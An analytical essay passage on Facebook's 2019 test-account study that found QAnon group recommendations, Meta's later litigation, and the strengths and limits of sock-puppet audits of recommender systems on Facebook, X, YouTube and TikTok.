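Facebook also said that hate speech made up only 0.05 percent of the content people viewed. A platform-wide average can be that low even when a few feeds, like the Indian test user's, are full of hate.

It is plausible that the Carol report "helped inform" the QAnon ban, since someone deciding on the ban could easily have read it, and such a modest claim is hard to disprove. But if the report was persuasive, Facebook waited thirteen months to act on it and then left most of the groups up for several more weeks. In 2019, it could have stopped recommending QAnon while letting the groups stay on the site, which would have directly addressed what the test had found.

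Facebook also objected more generally that Haugen's documents were a "curated selection" that did not fairly represent its work. It cited $13 billion in safety spending and a staff of more than 40,000. Brian Boland, a former executive who spent more than a decade at the company, told CBS News that the documents matched his own experience. If the selection is misleading, Facebook has a good way to correct it, which is to publish the "more rigorous" research that followed the Indian test.

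### Policy and litigation since 2025

In October 2021 Facebook, which renamed itself Meta that month, told CBS News that it was still not recommending civic or political groups. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would phase political content back into its feeds and recommendations, with the amount depending on each user's behaviour. That was a reversal for posts, but it is unclear whether Meta was still withholding recommendations for civic and political groups in December 2026. Outsiders would struggle to find out, because in 2021 the company released no data on group recommendations and The Markup had to recruit its own panel.

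Lawsuits over children's safety have made more of Meta's internal research public. The best-known studies did not use test accounts, though with so much evidence, others may well have. In a 2020 study called Project Mercury, Meta and the research firm Nielsen asked selected users to deactivate their Facebook accounts for a week. Those who did reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves less with others. According to TechSpot, Meta ended the project and questioned its validity, attributing the results to negative press about social media.

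Tech Oversight (2025), a campaign group, also cites court filings alleging that a 2022 internal audit found Instagram's "Accounts You May Follow" feature had recommended 1.4 million potentially inappropriate adults to teenagers in a single day. Such an audit measures the scale of a problem across a platform, which a test with one invented user cannot do, but it shows less about what any particular teenager did before the suggestion appeared or what happened afterward.

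Four states' trial against Meta opened in Oakland, California, in August 2026. MLex (2026) reported that the states showed jurors internal documents as evidence that teenagers on Instagram were more likely than adults to see harmful content. That month, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over harm to children's mental health, according to Hinchliffe (2026) in *'The Social Reckoning' is Frances Haugen's story, not Mark Zuckerberg's*. Juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles had ruled against Meta earlier that year. These cases concern children's safety, so they do not test Haugen's claims about QAnon or political groups.

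Haugen told Pascual in June 2026 that things were worse than when she leaked the documents. In October, the month Aaron Sorkin's film about her opened, Reason interviewed her for *Whistleblower Frances Haugen trashes Facebook's flawed fact-checkers* (2026). She blamed algorithmic recommendations and designs that reward virality and compulsive use more than bad content, and said that changing the design could often reduce harm without censorship. She also wants platforms to be more open about how they rank and recommend content.

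The film's chronology is unreliable. Haugen told Cadwalladr that it was "inspired by" events, and that it interweaves her disclosures with the attack on the Capitol, although she came forward about nine months after the attack. The film also concentrates on the United States. Haugen told Hinchliffe she regretted that the script had no natural way to bring in Facebook's problems abroad, because Sheryl Sandberg, the company's former chief operating officer, was not a character.

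Meta's recent defence has been about teenagers. A spokesman told RNZ (2025) that its safety measures for them were effective and that the lawsuit misrepresented its work. At the Oakland trial, the company's lawyer Paul Schmidt told jurors that Meta believed it had a responsibility to act both on its own and with teenagers and parents (Ortutay, 2026, *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach*).

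## What test accounts can show about real users

Whether Facebook turned people like Carol Smith into QAnon believers depends on what its software recommended to them, which recommendations they followed, and how the material they then saw affected their beliefs. The 2019 test directly measured only the recommendations, because a researcher made Carol's choices for her.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a million real users start out like Carol. If Facebook recommends a QAnon group to 80 percent of them, 2 percent of those join, and the group persuades a tenth of the joiners, 1,600 people become believers. If Facebook recommends it to only 5 percent, with the other rates unchanged, 100 do. Carol's test provides evidence about how often Facebook recommends such groups, but not about how many users join them or are persuaded.

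### How much one account can prove

Suppose a share *p* of all accounts set up and run like Carol's would get a QAnon suggestion within a week. If a researcher runs *n* such accounts independently, the chance that all of them get one is *pⁿ*. When all of them do, statisticians usually reject values of *p* that would make this result less than 5 percent likely. The lowest remaining value is 0.05^(1/*n*), the one-sided 95 percent lower bound.

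| Accounts run, all with the same outcome | Lower bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

Carol's account therefore rules out only rates below 5 percent. Even if Karen Jones's account was never shown a conspiracy theory, up to 95 percent of accounts like hers might have been.

The formula holds only if the accounts are independent and the researcher reports all of them, including those with unremarkable results. Twenty accounts that start on the same morning are shown the same news and popular groups, so they may provide only as much evidence as a much smaller number of independent accounts. *p* also describes invented users with no friends, so a hundred copies of Carol would raise the bound to 97 percent without revealing anything about a woman with 300 friends and ten years of likes.

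One account is enough, however, to prove that Facebook's safeguards can fail. The platform recommended QAnon to Carol only months after Zuckerberg's assurance about conspiracy groups.

Small tests are also fast, since one employee can run an account for a week and repeat the test whenever engineers change the software. The daily record also preserves the order of events, which averages over millions of users omit.

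### Why a test needs a comparison account

A test user's feed can get worse because of the recommender, what the researcher clicked, or events in the world. The Indian test mixed all three. The researcher could have run a second account that started on the same day, followed the same first pages and accepted no suggestions. Its feed would also have included posts about the fighting with Pakistan, so any extra gore in the original account's feed would have come from accepting Facebook's suggestions.

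That twin would still not show whether the recommender was worse than the other ways people find groups, such as friends, links and searches. To make that comparison, a researcher needs an account that keeps adding groups but finds them in those other ways. Karen could not serve as either kind of twin for Carol because she started with different politics.

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024) included such a control. In August 2022, simulated users watched 40 videos on a topic such as the alt-right and then tried to get rid of the resulting recommendations, while control accounts only refreshed the homepage. Clicking "Not interested" worked best, removing 88 percent of the unwanted homepage recommendations on average, but it had little effect on the suggestions beside a video.

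A test user who never declines anything is a poor stand-in for someone who uses that button. But when Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American adults, 44 percent did not know the button existed.

### Gateway groups

Facebook's Drebbel project studied how real users reached harmful groups. The published figures come from Facebook's *Identifying pathways to harmful groups about nudity* (2021), an internal note about American groups with at least 60 violations for nudity or sexual activity in one month. They don't measure how often people joined QAnon groups, but the method would work for any kind of group. One employee commented that the team was already using it on a militia network in Ethiopia.

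The researchers trained a classifier to predict, from the list of groups a user had joined, whether that user would end up in one of the harmful groups. They then recalculated each user's probability after every group the user joined. If the probability jumped for many users after they joined a particular group, the researchers called that group a "gateway group".

The method had some predictive power. Facebook judged 47 of the top 100 gateway groups unfit to recommend, 42 of them only after the analysis had run. But a jump in probability doesn't prove that the gateway group caused it. Someone already looking for sexual content may join a tame group before an explicit one. The researchers warned that not all gateway groups were a problem in their own right.

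"Groups You Should Join" was the largest listed source of joins from gateway groups to the harmful ones, with about 1.23 million confirmed joins, over five times as many as search. Like the 2016 figure of 64 percent for extremist groups, this figure measures how people joined, and some of them would have joined another way.

The note also compares users who had joined a top gateway group. Of those exposed to "Groups You Should Join", 10.77 percent eventually joined a group unfit for recommendation, against 8.78 percent of those not exposed. If the two sets of users were otherwise alike, the suggestions raised the rate by about two percentage points, and roughly four in five of the exposed users who joined would have done so anyway. But the two sets may well have differed, since the researchers did not describe assigning exposure at random, and people who see more suggestions probably use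 groups more.

Facebook had better evidence on a feature that suggested people to invite, because it had withheld the feature from some users in a long-running experiment. Roughly equal shares of users with and without it ended up in groups unfit for recommendation. Invitations themselves still mattered, since people who had already joined a top gateway group received about 730,000 invitations to the harmful groups, 35 percent of the total. A fifth of these 730,000 came from "super-inviters", who invited people in bulk.

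Super-inviters were even more important in the "Stop the Steal" groups. According to *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023), a draft by House committee staff, 0.3 percent of members sent 30 percent of the invitations. The first of these groups gained 361,292 members in under 23 hours on 4 and 5 November 2020. A month earlier, Facebook had stopped recommending groups less than 21 days old. Unless that measure failed, the group grew without being recommended by the software that had suggested QAnon to Carol, though News Feed ranking may still have spread the group's posts.

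The committee's staff concluded that poor moderation and inconsistent policies contributed more to the attack than recommendation algorithms did. The growth of that first group supports that conclusion for "Stop the Steal", but it is weaker evidence about QAnon in 2019, when Facebook was still freely recommending QAnon groups.

### Audits with a baseline

Outside researchers call a study that uses simulated accounts a sock-puppet audit. They have no access to a platform's logs, but several teams have since made the comparisons that Facebook's tests lacked.

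*Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) examined Twitter's "Who to Follow" suggestions in the autumn of 2022. The researchers created 20 accounts, each of which began by following one candidate in a close US Senate race. Half then followed people Twitter suggested, while the other half ignored the suggestions and followed people their existing contacts had retweeted. The researchers also collected data on 928 real followers of the same candidates.

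| | Followed Twitter's suggestions | Followed retweeted users | Real followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican start: right-leaning contacts | 19.6% | 78.9% | 42.5% |
| Republican start: tweets about false election stories | 0.21% | 0.74% | 0.62% |
| Democratic start: left-leaning contacts | 40.5% | 51.2% | 46.7% |
| Democratic start: tweets about false election stories | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |

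The middle column shows that accounts that ignored Twitter's suggestions could have seen more than three times as much misinformation as the Republican accounts' 0.21 percent. Without that comparison, a reader might take the 0.21 percent as proof that Twitter was feeding its users misinformation. For the Democratic accounts, the method made little difference.

There were only five accounts of each kind, and Twitter suspended one of them. Each began with a single contact, so one odd early suggestion could have changed all the later ones. Duskin and colleagues suspected this was why some Republican accounts ended up with mostly left-leaning contacts. The accounts also never liked or replied to anything. Still, the real Republican followers fell between the two sets of test accounts on both measures, as expected if people combine Twitter's suggestions with their own choices.

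Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) went further on YouTube by having bots copy real people's choices. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) describes this design, called "counterfactual bots". One bot behaves like a real person, while its twin follows YouTube's recommendations at random. The difference between what the two see estimates what the recommender adds to that person's own taste. The twins saw less partisan material than the first bots, especially when the real person watched a lot of it, which suggests that YouTube's recommendations were pulling heavy partisans towards the centre.

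Haroon and colleagues (2023) had found that YouTube consistently recommended videos that matched the politics of simulated partisans. The two results are compatible, because a recommender can offer a conservative mostly conservative videos and still offer fewer than that person would have picked. Carol's test resembles Haroon's design, so it can't show whether a recommender leads conservatives to QAnon or shows them less of it than they would find for themselves. This objection is weaker in her case, because her researcher had imagined someone with no taste for conspiracy theories.

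*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024) used 120 accounts on X (formerly Twitter) from 2 October to 19 November 2024. Thirty followed left-leaning news outlets and leading Democrats, thirty followed their right-leaning counterparts, thirty followed a balanced mixture, and thirty followed nobody. The balanced accounts were the baseline, and they ran during the same election campaign as the others.

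The researchers counted how often each author outside an account's own network appeared per 1,000 tweets, giving more weight to tweets near the top of the feed. To measure amplification, they added 1 to both the partisan and balanced accounts' figures, then divided the partisan figure by the balanced one. An author who scored 2 in left-leaning feeds and 1 in balanced ones would have a ratio of 3/2, or 50 percent amplification. Leading partisan voices exceeded 50 percent in the feeds of accounts on their own side, and X showed both sides less of their opponents.

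In Ye and colleagues' audit of X, the accounts that followed nobody got a feed that leaned right. Among the 20 authors they saw most, right-leaning ones made up 30 percent of exposure and left-leaning ones 13 percent. This is the closest later parallel to the Indian account's first week, before it had followed anything. The researchers kept their accounts from clicking on anything because clicks create feedback that is hard to standardise, so the audit measured X's starting bias well but could not record a journey like Carol's.

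The test accounts in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) interacted with videos. The team ran 64 accounts in September 2025 and four more in January 2026, all through American servers. A language model read each video's description and transcript and judged whether the account's invented user would be interested in it. If so, the account watched the video to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. Cooking was the neutral comparison topic.

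In one part of the audit, eight accounts per topic began by watching 25 videos about flat-earth theory, vaccines, climate change or US politics. Over the next 15 days, TikTok showed the politics accounts 5,117 videos on their topic, the flat-earth accounts 735, the vaccine accounts 126 and the climate accounts only 6. Cooking videos took over the feeds of the accounts outside politics. TikTok evidently did not promote every controversial interest, and it treated flat-earthers quite differently from the way Facebook treated Carol.

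Cooking videos took over partly because the researchers' accounts also liked every one that came up. A real flat-earther with no interest in recipes might have kept a flat-earth feed for longer. The four later accounts watched political videos from both sides, and TikTok showed them mostly left-leaning ones. Pecher and colleagues noted that events in the United States at the time might explain this. A cooking account cannot correct for the effect of political news. Even if all four accounts drifted the same way, the formula above gives a lower bound of only 47 percent.

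### Real people's feeds and beliefs

Researchers can avoid inventing users by comparing two feeds for the same real person. Milli and colleagues (2025) studied 806 Americans on Twitter in February 2023, collecting each person's ranked and chronological feeds at the same moment. The ranked feeds had more emotional posts and more attacks on political opponents, which were not necessarily what people said they preferred.

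Efstratiou and colleagues reanalysed these data, matching 188 right-leaning participants with 188 left-leaning ones. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter the year before, appeared in 94 of the 376 chronological feeds and 179 of the ranked ones. Right-leaning accounts gained more from ranking than others, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled for posting style, verification and whether Musk had replied to or reposted the account. A test account could have recorded the tilt to the right, but finding a likely reason for it required data on what the accounts were posting and who was promoting them.

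Test-account studies don't show how a feed affects people's opinions. To measure that, researchers have to change real users' feeds and survey them afterwards. In the autumn of 2020, Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. The results, published in 2023, showed that this greatly changed what those users saw but had no measurable effect on political polarization.

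Bagchi and colleagues (2024) objected that Facebook had altered its normal feed during the experiment. The dates in *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* support this objection. In October Facebook began demoting posts that its software rated as possible hate speech or incitement, and from 7 November it also demoted low-quality news. It withdrew most of these measures in early December. People who kept the ranked feed therefore saw less of this material than usual for much of the experiment, and the study is weak evidence about the feed of 2019.

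Two later experiments on X did find effects. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in people's feeds for ten days during the 2024 campaign. People who saw more of these posts felt about two points colder towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw fewer felt about two points warmer. In a seven-week experiment in 2023, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) found that people who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became somewhat more conservative on several current issues. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. People had followed conservative activists while using the ranked feed, and they kept following them after switching to the chronological one.

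Someone who joined a QAnon group in 2019 at Facebook's suggestion would still have been a member in 2020, and a chronological feed would have kept showing them the group's posts. Earlier group suggestions could therefore have had lasting effects even though the Meta experiment showed no effect.

Averages can also hide rare conversions. If a hundred thousand out of a hundred million users became committed believers and each moved 50 points on a 100-point scale, the average would move by 0.05 points, a small fraction of the shift that Piccardi and colleagues detected.
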